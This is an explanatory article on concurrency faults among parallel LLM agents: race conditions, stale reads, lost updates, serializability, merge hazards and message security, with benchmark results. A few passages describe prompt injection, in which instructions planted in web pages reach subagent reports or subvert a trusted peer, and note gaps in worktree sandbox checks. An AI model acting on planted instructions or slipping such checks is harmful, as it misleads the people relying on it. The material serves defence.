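# Race conditions and insecure communication among LLM agents working in parallel

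## How agents delegate work in parallel, and what can go wrong

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or query a database, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text for the model to read before its next step. In a multi-agent system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents, its subagents. Each subagent works in its own context, which is the text the model reads when it decides what to do. Often several subagents run at once, reading and changing the same files, database rows or running services (shared state) and sending messages to one another and to the orchestrator.

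Agents working in parallel can fail in two ways that are both much older than language models. In a race condition, the order in which agents read and write data can spoil the result even when every agent does its own part correctly. If messages between agents are unprotected, someone else can also read, forge, alter or resend them.

Parallel subagents are in ordinary use. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these tools, found in March 2026 that most coding agents supported them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts subagents in the background by default, allows 20 at a time, and lets them start their own subagents, up to three layers deep. OpenAI offers developers parallel subagents for GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, with a default limit of three active subagents and no fixed maximum. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kimi Agent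 Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. As of June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex still delegated only when the user requested it, according to its manual page *Subagents*, but by September OpenAI had an "Ultra" setting at which ChatGPT delegates suitable work on its own.

Delegating work to parallel agents is appealing because they can cover more ground in less time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research product beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, while using about 15 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a chat. Those agents only looked things up. In Claude Code, Epoch AI also notes, each agent can change the repository the others are working in, so they can interfere with one another's work. OpenAI advises preferring one agent where several would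 contend over the same mutable resource.

### One delegation from start to finish

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, gives an example in which an orchestrator directs two coding agents. A user wants a new feature and a cleaner helper module, `utils.py`. The orchestrator gives the feature to subagent A, which will write `main.py` and call a function named `f_A` from `utils.py`. It gives the clean-up to subagent B, which will rename that function to `func_A`.

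A starts with little context. In Claude Code, a new subagent normally receives neither the conversation so far nor the files that the orchestrator has read. It works from a delegation message that the orchestrator writes. Subagents in Cursor, another coding tool, also start with a clean context. A may also get a snapshot of the repository's status and a list of the other named agents, both from when it started. If the delegation message doesn't mention that B is about to rename things, A won't find out unless it happens to look.

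Each agent has its own context, but the agents usually share a disk. In the Agents API, OpenAI's service for hosting agents, the coordinator and its subagents share one filesystem. Claude Code starts a subagent in the orchestrator's working directory unless its settings call for a git worktree, which is a separate checkout of the repository.

Now A opens `utils.py`. The text of the file goes into A's context and stays there as it was. Lyu and colleagues describe contexts as append-only: each step adds text at the end, and nothing goes back to revise what is already there. One reason is cost. For every token the model computes intermediate values that depend on all the tokens before it, and the serving software keeps those values so that the next step has to process only the new text. An edit near the top would make the stored values after it useless. So when the file changes on disk, the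 copy in A's context does not. A goes on treating `f_A` as the function's name until it reads the file again or gets notice of the change. (Some tools condense a long context into a summary, but a summary of an old value is still old.)

Then A reasons about what to write. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so a few thousand tokens of reasoning take seconds to minutes. Saving a file takes milliseconds. Yang and colleagues call this gap temporal asymmetry. For a rough estimate of its effect, suppose that other agents save a given file at random moments, on average once every five minutes. The chance that at least one save falls within a window of *w* minutes is 1 − e^(−*w*/5). If a conventional program reads the file and writes its change five milliseconds later, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. If an agent thinks for one minute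 between reading and writing, the chance is 18%, and for three minutes it is 45%. Real agents don't save at random moments, and some tools are slow as well (a test suite can run for an hour), but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the assumptions were off by a good deal.

In the example, B saves the renamed module while A is still reasoning. A then writes `main.py` with an import of `f_A`, and both agents report success. In Claude Code, each report is the subagent's final message. In OpenAI's API, the root agent waits for updates in a mailbox and can also send its subagents further messages or interrupt them. In both systems, the orchestrator combines the two reports of success into one, even though the import is broken. This error shows up when someone runs the program, unlike the faulty software image that two "successful" agents left on a live server cluster in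 a test by Lyu and colleagues.

A and B never wrote to the same file. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of university course slides, gives the test that catches them anyway. Write R for the set of things a task reads and W for the set it writes. Two tasks are independent only if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅,

that is, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. Here `utils.py` is in both W_B and R_A. The test is easy to apply once the sets are known, and the difficulty with LLM agents is that they mostly aren't. An agent decides what to open as it goes, and it tends to open a lot: Lyu and colleagues mention agents that search entire repositories for context.

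### Channels, protocols and trust boundaries

A's problem came from a shared file, but agents affect one another through several channels. Some of these cross a trust boundary, beyond which the receiver can't assume that it knows who sent the data or that it arrived unaltered.

| Channel | Who else can reach it | Does it cross a trust boundary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function call inside one process | Only code in that process | No |
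| Shared files | Programs with access to the same directory | Not for one user's own agents; yes if several users or jobs share the disk |
| Message queue or mailbox | Whoever can log in to the queue | Not inside a single private runtime; yes if other teams or services use it |
| Local port on one machine | Other programs on the machine, sometimes web pages in its browser | Yes |
| HTTP between organisations | Networks along the way, and the other organisation | Yes |

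Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a host, which is the AI application; a client inside the host, which sends requests; and a server, which offers the tools and runs them. Under the specification of 28 July 2026, each request is independent, and the protocol has no sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls gives the model an explicit handle to pass back. With that release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

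MCP also shows that security can depend on the channel even when the messages are identical. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a client can talk to a server over the input and output streams of a program that the client launched, or over HTTP. The streams are a private pipe between the two programs. A web page can reach an HTTP server on a local port through DNS rebinding, even though the traffic never leaves the machine. The page's domain name starts to point at the visitor's machine, and the browser then lets the page's scripts send requests there. The HTTP rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore require servers to check the header that shows which site a request came from. They also recommend that a local server listen only on the machine's internal address, because other computers on the network can reach a server that listens on every network interface.

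Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that connects agents, including those built and run by different companies. An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a document describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives messages and finally a result. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The same article lists production uses, including on Huawei phones, where the system's assistant hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. A planner can thus delegate to a vendor's agent it has not worked with before. The Agentic AI Foundation notes elsewhere that A2A does not cover the tools that agent calls inside its own process.

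The table describes channels, but even a private channel can carry text that shouldn't be trusted. A subagent may have read a web page with planted instructions, which can end up in its report. For this reason, Claude Code scans each subagent's final report. It neutralizes text that imitates its system markers and puts a warning line above certain suspicious patterns. It also labels the report as the subagent's words, which carry no authority from the user. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether content is malicious.

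### Terms for order and terms for messages

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent operations run. For example, two flatmates each look in the fridge, see no milk, and go out for a bottle, so they end up with two. If one had looked after the other came back, they would have bought only one.

An atomic operation is one that no other agent can interrupt or see half done. A ticket dispenser at a cheese counter works this way, since two customers who reach for it together can't pull out the same number. Agents can get the same effect by creating a directory in a file system, which either succeeds or fails because the directory already exists. The UT Austin slides use this to divide up work. The agent that creates the directory named after a task takes that task, and the other agent picks a different one. Reading a file, thinking for a minute and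 then writing is not atomic, even if the read and the write are quick.

A concurrent run is serializable if it has the same result as some order in which the participants worked one after another. Say a jacket costs £100, and two shop assistants change the tag, one to add 10% and the other to take £5 off. If they work one after the other, the price ends up at £105 or £104.50, depending on who goes first, and either counts as correct. If both read £100 before either writes, the price ends up at £110 or £95, which neither order produces. For agents, Lyu and colleagues require that every agent see what it would have seen at its place in the order, and that the final state be the one that order would leave behind. The run that broke the import wasn't serializable, because a careful B would have found the call in `main.py` and renamed it too if A had finished first, and A would have read the new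 name if B had finished first.

Message security is separate from serializability and is described with four other terms. Authentication means establishing who is at the other end. Integrity means that the content is what the sender sent. Confidentiality means that only the intended reader can read it. Freshness means that the message is current and has not already served its purpose. A message can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, if an operator sends a signed instruction to restart a server and somebody else resends the same bytes a week later, the second message is still authentic and intact, but it is not fresh.

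### Three sources of trouble

Agents can interfere with each other's work even when all of them are honest, as A and B did. Encrypting every message would not have prevented the problem. Controlling the order of the agents' actions and what they can see of each other's changes does help. Ways to do this include separate copies of the files, locks, a check for conflicts before a write, or a notice to A that `utils.py` has changed.

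A different problem arises when an outsider with no legitimate role in the system can reach a place where messages pass, such as an open port, a queue without a password or an unencrypted link. The outsider might send A a forged note that `utils.py` is final and needs no second look. The security non-profit OWASP classes this kind of attack as insecure inter-agent communication. Locks don't prevent it, since A would take every lock correctly and still act on the forgery. Cryptographic protections such as mutual TLS work well against it. Mutual TLS encrypts the connection and requires both ends to prove their identity with certificates, so the outsider can neither read the traffic nor pass for B.

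It does much less against a properly authenticated peer that is malicious or compromised. B's certificate can be valid and its message recent and unaltered, but the content can still be false. An attacker may be able to make an LLM agent send false content without stealing a key, by planting an instruction in something the agent reads. The remaining defences are to limit what B can do and to check what it reports. Defaults do not always provide these limits. In OpenAI's Agents API, for example, subagents inherit the configured MCP tools and their credentials.

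Bad timing, a forged note and a subverted subagent can all produce the same broken import, so it can be hard to tell afterward which of them caused it. A developer using the Agents API can trace a command to the subagent that ran it, but the event stream does not include a full transcript of the messages the agents sent one another.

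## How parallel agents corrupt shared state

On a live Kubernetes cluster, Lyu and colleagues recorded a less obvious failure than the broken import. Kubernetes is software that keeps programs running across a group of servers. An operator describes each program in a deployment, which names a container image (the packaged program) and the number of copies to run. In the test, a faulty rollout had put several deployments on the wrong image, and two agents started work at the same time.

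A repair agent had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Its task came from AIOpsLab, a set of cloud incidents that Microsoft Research built for testing agents. A canary agent had to prepare a canary release for the next version of one service, `geo`, by reading the service's current image and creating a deployment called `geo-canary` with the same image and no running copies. A canary is an extra deployment that receives a small share of live traffic, so that problems show up there before they reach all users.

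### The canary case, second by second

| Time | What happens | Image of `geo` | Image of `geo-canary` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The faulty rollout is in place | bad | does not exist |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the deployments and finds three on the wrong image: `geo`, `profile` and `reservation` | bad | does not exist |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads the image of `geo` | bad | does not exist |
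| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates `geo-canary` with the image it read | bad | bad |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent restores the three deployments on its list | good | bad |

Before finishing, the repair agent listed the deployments once more. The canary was now on the list, but the agent decided it was not part of the incident. Both agents reported success. Because the canary had no running copies, no alarm went off, and the bad image would have started serving users at the next release.

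This would not happen if the agents ran one after the other, in either order. If the repair agent goes first, `geo` is already on the good image when the canary agent copies it. If the canary agent goes first, the repair agent lists four deployments on the wrong image and fixes all four.

The trouble comes from two dependencies that point in opposite directions. Suppose one agent reads something and another agent later changes it. In any serial order that explains the run, the reader has to come before the writer, because otherwise it would have seen the new value. Database researchers call this an antidependency, or read-write dependency. With an arrow from the agent that must come first to the agent that must follow, the canary run gives:

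- canary agent → repair agent, because the canary agent read the image of `geo` at 4.5 s and the repair agent changed it at 8.2 s;
- repair agent → canary agent, because the repair agent listed the deployments before 4.5 s and the canary agent added one at 6.1 s.

The arrows form a cycle, so no serial order can satisfy both. Checking for a cycle is the standard test for serializability in database theory. The full test also includes an arrow when one agent reads what another wrote, and when both write the same thing. A run without a cycle is always serializable, but one with a cycle can still end, by luck, in a state that some serial order would have produced. Comparing the end states rules that out here.

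The two agents never wrote to the same object. The canary agent's information was still correct when the agent used it, because the image it read at 4.5 s was the image `geo` had at 6.1 s, so checking again just before writing would have found nothing wrong. Only the repair agent used an outdated list when it wrote.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems right for the canary agent but less clear for the repair agent, whose task was to find every affected deployment and whose final check showed the canary. A more careful model might have inspected the canary's image. If that check had run before 6.1 s, though, it would have shown nothing suspicious.

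### Lost updates, stale reads and late corrections

Most faults that parallel agents produce already have names. One is the lost update, in which one agent's write overwrites another's. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents read the same version of `utils.py`. One speeds up a function and the other fixes a bug in a different function. Each saves the whole file, so the second save erases the first agent's change, and neither agent gets an error.

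*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper about software that sits between agents and the text they share, defines this loss as a condition that a program can check from a log. The condition is met when two agents read the same version of an item and both save changes based on it, the second without rereading the item after the first save. The check ignores what the text means, so it doesn't measure how much the loss matters.

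A stale read can do damage without any overwriting. In another of Khan's examples, four agents work on a bug in the web framework Django. One is writing a script that changes the database and another is writing tests, and both have read a shared description that lists the database as PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite. The script and the tests are consistent with each other, but both are for the wrong database.

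Corrections can also arrive too late. Suppose an agent broadcasts a plan to email all customers, and a second agent replies that people who have unsubscribed must be left out. If a third agent has already started sending, the correction is no use. Yang and colleagues call this a stale correction, and it can happen even when every message arrives intact. They treat a mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it, so a stale correction has the same structure as a stale read: the third agent read its mailbox, the second agent changed the contents, and the third agent acted on what it had read.

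### Four anomalies defined on a log

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, precisely defines four faults. In each operation in his model, an agent reads some items and the list of available tools, then generates its output, and then commits its writes in a single step. A log records what each operation read and wrote, and when. Khan used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a small system, to show that each of the four faults can occur with only one or two agents.

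Stale generation is the stale read with its timing spelled out. It occurs when operations *i* and *j* belong to different agents, *i* reads an item that *j* writes, and

read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*,

with the value that *i* read different from the value that *j* wrote. For example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. In the meantime the user, through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The first agent books the 14th. The canary case also qualifies, if the list of deployments counts as an item, but only because of the repair agent's outdated list. The copied image does not meet the condition, because `geo` changed after the canary agent had already written.

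A phantom tool is one that is available when an agent plans to use it but gone when the agent commits. For example, an agent might decide to issue a refund through a payments tool, and an administrator might withdraw the tool while the agent is composing the request. Databases have no close counterpart, since the operations available to a transaction don't normally change while it runs. This is probably the easiest of the four to notice, because a call to a missing tool usually fails with an error.

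A causal cascade begins when the system cancels an operation and rolls back its writes. Any other operation that relied on those writes and stays in force is then based on withdrawn data. Khan tested this with a planner that wrote a plan for handling a support ticket, an executor that read the plan and committed a result, and a supervisor that could retract the plan. He ran 200 sessions with each of three models. As supervisor, Claude Haiku 4.5 never retracted a plan, GPT-4o mini retracted 15.5% and Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5%. In all 120 sessions with a retraction, a system without protection left the executor's result standing, which was inevitable because nothing in such a system undoes the result. The difference between the models is more informative, because it means the choice of supervisor can determine whether this fault is frequent or absent.

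The last anomaly, tool-effect reordering, can happen with only one agent. The agent issues two or more writes in one order, but they take effect in another. If it calls "create the account" and then "email the customer a link to it", the customer may get a link that doesn't work yet. Rolling back helps little because the email can't be unsent.

### Cases from released software

LangGraph is a widely used framework in which agents and other processing steps are nodes in a graph and share state through named fields. A developer can give a field a merge function, called a reducer. Without one, a new value replaces the old value. LangGraph stops with an error if two nodes write to a field without a reducer in the same step, but it shows no error if a later node overwrites what earlier nodes have built up.

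In May 2026 a user of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance built on LangGraph, reported that the to-do list was visible while the agents worked but vanished at the end of the run. According to the project's regression test, a later node caused the loss when its update set the list to an empty value. Khan reproduced the bug on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, where two items he had put on the list disappeared unless he used a merge function. The project's fix then conflicted with a LangChain component that declares the same field with a different type, and removing the fix brings the bug back.

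Khan calls this a silent lost update, which fairly describes the result, but it isn't much of a race condition. The overwriting node comes later in the graph, so the list always disappears, whatever the timing. The case does show that LangGraph by default lets a write replace a shared value regardless of its current contents, which is necessary for a lost update.

Khan's test of Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory, comes closer to a real race condition. Several agents can share one block of memory, and according to Letta's documentation, simultaneous edits can lose updates. Khan asked four GPT-4o agents to read a shared plan and append their next step, all at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions were lost, so an average of one per round survived.

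The reordering case concerns ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tools. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them all at once. Each call takes effect when it finishes, so the fastest takes effect first. Khan gave models a job with five steps that have to happen in order: create a database, run its migrations, load reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. The prompt did not ask for parallel calls.

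GPT-4o mini nevertheless put several calls into one turn in all 30 of its runs. The effects came out of order in 22 of them, including all 18 in which it requested the five steps together. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Llama 3.2 combined calls in 3 of 30 runs, and 2 of those had effects out of order. Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call at a time, so its effects stayed in order.

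Khan simulated the tools with artificial delays, and when he made all the delays equal, the order was always right. The rate of 22 in 30 therefore depends on his delays as well as on the model, and is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The flaw in the component is real, however, and hard to spot, because ToolNode returns the results in the order of the requests even if the effects happened in another order. The transcript looked correct in all 33 turns with combined calls. A developer could introduce the fault without changing any code, by upgrading to a model that behaves differently.

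### Inference time and the chance of staleness

In most of these faults, something changes between an agent's read and its write. The earlier estimate for a single file extends to everything an agent has read. If other agents change some part of it at an average rate *r*, with each change independent of the others, the chance that something the agent knows has become stale after a time *T* is

P = 1 − e^(−*rT*).

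If writes arrive at random, averaging one every five minutes, the chance that at least one lands during a two-minute inference is about 33%. The median inference in the S-Bus experiments took 131 seconds, which raises the chance to 35% at the same write rate.

The rate *r* counts changes to anything the agent has read, made by anyone. An agent that has read 60 files, each of which changes once in five hours, faces the same one change per five minutes. If nine other agents each change something it has read every five minutes, the chance of staleness after two minutes is 97%. For a conventional program that needs 5 milliseconds, the chance would be about 0.015%. Faster inference helps, but when *rT* is this large, halving the time only lowers the chance from 97% to 83%.

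Real agents don't write independently. An orchestrator often starts its subagents together, so they tend to read the same files at the start and save their work around the same time. The first to finish may then make the others' information stale all at once. But subagents with well-separated tasks may never touch each other's files. The formula also counts every change, including ones that don't affect the agent. If only a fraction *p* of the changes matter, the rate becomes *pr*. With *p* at 30%, the 33% falls to 11%.

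### Measured rates and what they depend on

Faults are easy to produce when agents share state without coordination. In the S-Bus paper, Khan had four agents write to one key under a last-write-wins rule, and all 20 trials ended in silent overwrites. Overwrites were expected, since the key could hold only one agent's text. The trials confirm that the losses are silent, but they don't measure how often agents end up in this situation.

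Lyu and colleagues likewise made their ten pairs of tasks collide by taking existing tasks that did not conflict and building a second task to conflict with each. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

In his paper on the four anomalies, Khan reports stale generation rates of 1%, 35% and 100% for three small workflows, each run for 100 GPT-4o sessions. The lowest and highest rates follow from how the workflows were designed. In the 100% workflow, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could write. In the 1% workflow, an executor waited for a planner to finish, and the single fault occurred because an agent reread something when it shouldn't have. The design did not predetermine the 35% rate, which comes from a chain in which a reporter files a ticket, a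 second agent sets its priority and an engineer resolves it. A second run of that workflow gave 33%. Khan says he measured these rates to test his detector, and that they don't show how common stale generation is in real deployments.

He then tried six scenarios modelled on the published templates of LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for agents that converse. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 600 sessions, all in the one scenario where agents shared a workspace they could change. The other five had nothing that could go stale, so their zeros follow from the definition, as Khan concedes. The agents in these tests took turns, so stale generation doesn't require two models to run at once. It can happen when an agent relies on something it read before another agent's turn.

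Some of the changes were also trivial. In one of the 90 sessions, the executor had read that its task was to plan and execute the reorganisation of some files, and the planner then reworded this to say that it should continue executing it. To find out how often staleness matters, Khan gave agents the stale value and the fresh value in otherwise identical contexts and compared their decisions. In a task with three priority levels, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. With values from the recorded sessions, the result depended on the agent's role. A reviewer reached a different conclusion in 43 of 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor who was writing a new definition in none of 100. Thus in the editing workflow with its rate of 100%, about 30% of the individual faults made a difference. (In the recorded cases, the stale value was always an empty field that the agent had read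 before anyone filled it in, so they may not be typical.)

In 600 trials of the S-Bus experiments, each agent wrote its own item and only read the others. An LLM judge rated all the final results coherent, whether the agents had worked from fresh or stale information. This is a reason not to equate stale reads with failures, but nobody has checked the judge's coherence ratings against human ones, and coherent work can still be wrong, as the script and tests for the wrong database show.

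A system's layout mostly determines whether stale generation can occur. Khan examined sixteen common arrangements of agents. In six of them, one agent could read shared state while another agent running in the same step changed it. When he ran those six with three different models, stale generation appeared in 20 of 20 runs each time, but it never appeared in the other ten arrangements.

He adds that he has not found a deployed framework that leaves agents with stale data through a long inference. Letta, for instance, puts the current version of a shared memory block into the agent's context at every step, so its problem is lost writes. This holds for state that the framework itself manages, but coding and operations agents get much of their information through tools. No framework refreshed the repair agent's list of deployments, and none would refresh the old copy of `utils.py` that caused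 the broken import.

### The dispute over the MAST figures

Several papers cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that concurrency faults are common in practice. It sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into fourteen types, in a taxonomy called MAST. One of the taxonomy's three groups is "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues put this group's share of failures at 36.9% and give stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. Lyu and colleagues also cite a share of more than a third, which they say includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other. Khan disagrees, arguing that MAST records a different class of failure, to do with reasoning and coordination, and that none of its types corresponds to his anomalies.

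The definitions in MAST support Khan. The group has six failure types: an agent restarts a conversation without reason, fails to ask for clarification, drifts away from the task, withholds information, ignores what another agent told it, or acts in a way that doesn't match its own reasoning. All six describe an agent behaving badly, whereas the agents in the canary case did more or less what they should have. None refers to the order of reads and writes. The 36.9% figure also comes from a set of 210 traces. Over the full 1,642, Cemri and colleagues put the group's share at 32.3%.

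Some of the failures under these labels could be concurrency faults. An agent that seems to have ignored a correction may have acted before the correction arrived, and someone reading the transcript might not be able to tell. So the MAST figures don't rule out a contribution from concurrency, but they provide no estimate of it, and Yang and colleagues had no basis for attributing the whole group to stale reads. Their claim about another benchmark, Silo-Bench, has better support. Premature submissions made up 37.2% of failures there, which they attribute to the lack of a barrier, a point at which every agent waits until all the others have arrived. Submitting too early is at least a timing fault, though it can also result from poor judgement.

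Khan also ran his detector on the 600 of 1,242 public MAST traces that he could convert into the form it needs, and it found no stale generation. Statistically, that puts the rate in traces of this kind below about 0.6%. But stale generation requires one agent to read a shared item that another then changes, and few of the 600 traces included this. Most of the systems in MAST work by conversation, so the count of zero has little bearing on coding agents that share a repository.

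The claim that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph should also be dropped. Khan attributes it to Cemri and colleagues in the S-Bus paper, which came out a month before his paper on the four anomalies, but their study covers seven frameworks, none of which is LangGraph.

Khan searched GitHub for the error that LangGraph raises when two nodes write to the same field in one step, and found 34 outside projects with an issue or pull request that mentions it. At least some developers therefore run into the problem. This rough count leaves out silent losses and has no denominator, so it can't be turned into a rate. It may also include false alarms, since one user reported the error when the nodes were updating different fields.

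Nobody has yet measured how often these faults occur in production. To measure this, an operator would have to log what each agent read, which version it got, and when, but ordinary transcripts seldom record versions. The log would also have to cover reads from well before the current step. In one S-Bus workload, only 26% of the shared items that agents used in a given step had been fetched in that step, and almost all the rest came from earlier in the session.

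## Separate files, separate copies and automatic merging

One way to prevent these faults is to keep the agents apart by having them work at different times, write to different files, or work on separate copies that somebody merges afterwards. Lyu and colleagues find all three methods in existing agent systems. The methods deal fairly well with lost updates, but stale reads are harder to prevent because an agent that can't see the others' changes is more likely to work from outdated information.

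### One agent at a time

If each agent starts only after the previous one has finished, the run is serial and there is nothing to check at the end. Extra agents may still raise the success rate, but they no longer shorten the job.

Even then, the next agent needs current information. Lyu and colleagues describe two kinds of handoff that provide it. The next agent either inherits the full, updated context or starts with an empty one and has to read everything again. An agent that instead keeps its old context between turns may work from outdated information, which is how Khan could observe stale generation among agents that took turns.

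Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* advises against using a team for sequential tasks or edits to the same file. OpenAI suggests using parallel agents first for tasks that mostly involve reading, and being more careful when several agents write code at once.

### Separate files to write

An orchestrator can instead give each agent its own files to change and let all of them read everything. The agents' write sets then don't overlap (W_A ∩ W_B = ∅), which rules out lost updates as long as the agents follow the rule. But the rule omits the part of the independence test that concerns reads, so it doesn't prevent failures like the broken import and the canary case, where the agents complied with it.

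The orchestrator also has to know in advance what each agent will need to change. Some files are hard to assign to a single agent, such as the `__init__.py` of a Python package, because many new features require edits to them.

Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, depend on this method. According to Anthropic, teammates do not get separate worktrees, so each should own a different set of files because two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work. Claude Code uses file locking when teammates claim tasks from their shared list, so two can't take the same task. Anthropic describes no such lock for the files they edit, so the division of files depends on the agents' instructions.

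Agents working without a strict division can lose changes. In the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, a developer reported that he ran five Claude Code agents on one repository and found that about 24% of the intended changes had disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes, although the build still passed. This is an informal observation from someone building a product to prevent such losses, and he gave no details of the tasks or of how he counted. His method of comparing what each agent reported as done with what was in the repository is still useful for detecting lost changes.

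### A copy for each agent, and a merge

Git worktrees give each agent its own files and branch, so agents can't overwrite each other's unfinished work. Their changes stay separate until someone merges the branches.

Git merges two branches by comparing each with the last version they had in common. If only one branch changed certain lines, git uses that branch's version. If both branches changed the same lines in different ways, git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person or an agent. Git compares only text and does not check what the program does.

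Suppose `utils.py` has 40 lines and begins with a function `f_A`, which calculates the price of an order. Agent B renames it to `func_A` and updates every call it can find in its copy. Meanwhile, agent A adds a function `invoice` at the end of the file, and `invoice` calls `f_A`.

| Place in `utils.py` | Common version | A's branch | B's branch | After the merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line 1 | defines `f_A` | defines `f_A` | defines `func_A` | defines `func_A` |
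| After line 40 | nothing | `invoice`, which calls `f_A` | nothing | `invoice`, which calls `f_A` |

The changes are 40 lines apart, so git reports no conflict. Each branch worked before the merge, but the merged file calls a function that no longer exists. Python looks up the name only when `invoice` runs, so the program starts normally and fails at the first invoice.

Rerunning A's tests after the merge would catch this. The bug would be harder to catch if B kept the function's name but made it return pence instead of pounds, and updated all the callers in its own copy. Then `invoice` would run without an error but charge customers a hundred times too much, and only a test that checks the amount would reveal it.

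Lyu and colleagues liken the protection from copying and merging to read committed, a weak database setting in which a transaction sees only finished work but may see different versions of it at different moments. This seems to slightly understate the protection for an agent that stays in its worktree until the end. Such an agent reads from one fixed version, and git flags overlapping edits, so its protection is closer to a stronger setting called snapshot isolation. Snapshot isolation still allows write skew, in which two transactions each read something that the other changes but write in different places, as A and B did.

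Another LLM can review the merged code. Lyu and colleagues expect this to fail often, because the reviewer has to work out from the code alone what each agent intended, such as why one used an odd workaround. They give no measurements to support this.

### What worktrees added in CAID

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) provides the best evidence on worktrees. It presents CAID, a system in which a manager agent splits a programming job among engineer agents. The manager first makes a graph of the dependencies between pieces of work. A piece is ready to start only when every piece it depends on has been merged into the main branch, so an engineer that needs `utils.py` waits until that file is finished and merged. This prevents some of the stale reads that worktrees alone would allow, provided the graph is right and nobody changes `utils.py`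 again.

Each engineer works in its own worktree and runs the relevant tests before it commits. The manager then merges the commit. If git reports a conflict, the engineer has to pull in the main branch, fix the conflict and resubmit.

Geng and Neubig compared this with a single agent and with engineers who shared one workspace and were only told to keep to separate files. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In PaperBench, they had to write code to reproduce each of 20 research papers, and GPT-5 mini graded the code. In Commit0-Lite, they had to write 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of tests that passed.

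| Average score (%) | Single agent | Shared workspace | Worktrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaperBench, 2 engineers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite, 4 engineers | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues quote only the PaperBench results, where agents in a shared workspace did worse than one agent alone. On Commit0-Lite, agents in a shared workspace did better than one agent, and worktrees added another 3 points. Geng and Neubig suggest that the Commit0-Lite libraries have a clear file structure, so the manager can use instructions to keep the agents' work separate, whereas in PaperBench the manager has to infer a plan from the paper.

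The advantage of worktrees over a shared workspace is less certain than it looks in the table. Geng and Neubig tested the difference between CAID and the single agent for statistical significance (p = 0.046 on PaperBench and 0.006 on Commit0-Lite), but not the difference between worktrees and a shared workspace. Results also vary a lot between runs. Two CAID runs on one library, minitorch, scored 8.7% and 34.3%, mainly because the manager in the weaker run never assigned a file that most of the tests needed. A difference that large on one of 16 libraries changes the average by 1.6 points, so chance could explain the 3-point difference on Commit0-Lite. The 7.8-point difference on PaperBench is harder to attribute to chance, but a model grades the code there, and a good grade doesn't guarantee that the program works.

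With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID also took 15% longer than a single agent on PaperBench and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite it took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. The engineers worked in parallel, but merging and testing happened one commit at a time. CAID did produce better results, and a bigger budget alone doesn't seem to explain this, since a single agent scored about the same or slightly worse when given twice as many steps.

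In a trial on eight libraries, 60.2% of tests passed when the manager reviewed every engineer's code in each round, compared with 55.1% when the engineers checked their own. The runs with manager review took 64% longer.

Even with worktrees, the manager still needs to divide up the files. On the library simpy, four engineers with separate files scored 92.1%. With eight engineers, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, and the score fell to 44.3%. This is one example, but eight engineers also did worse than four on Commit0-Lite overall.

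### What current coding tools do

Claude Code gives a subagent its own worktree if the user asks or the subagent's definition requires it. The `/batch` command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in a worktree. While an agent works in a worktree, Claude Code blocks its file edits in the main checkout, commands that run there, and git commands that point there. It also refuses a command if the text doesn't make clear whether git would stay inside the worktree. However, Anthropic notes that these checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still change the main checkout.

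A worktree can be out of date from the start. By default, Claude Code creates it from the main branch on the server, without the user's unpushed commits. It fetches that branch only if the last fetch was more than 24 hours ago, so a new subagent may begin with code that is almost a day old. When subagents need to continue unfinished work, Anthropic recommends a setting that makes new worktrees start from the user's current commit instead.

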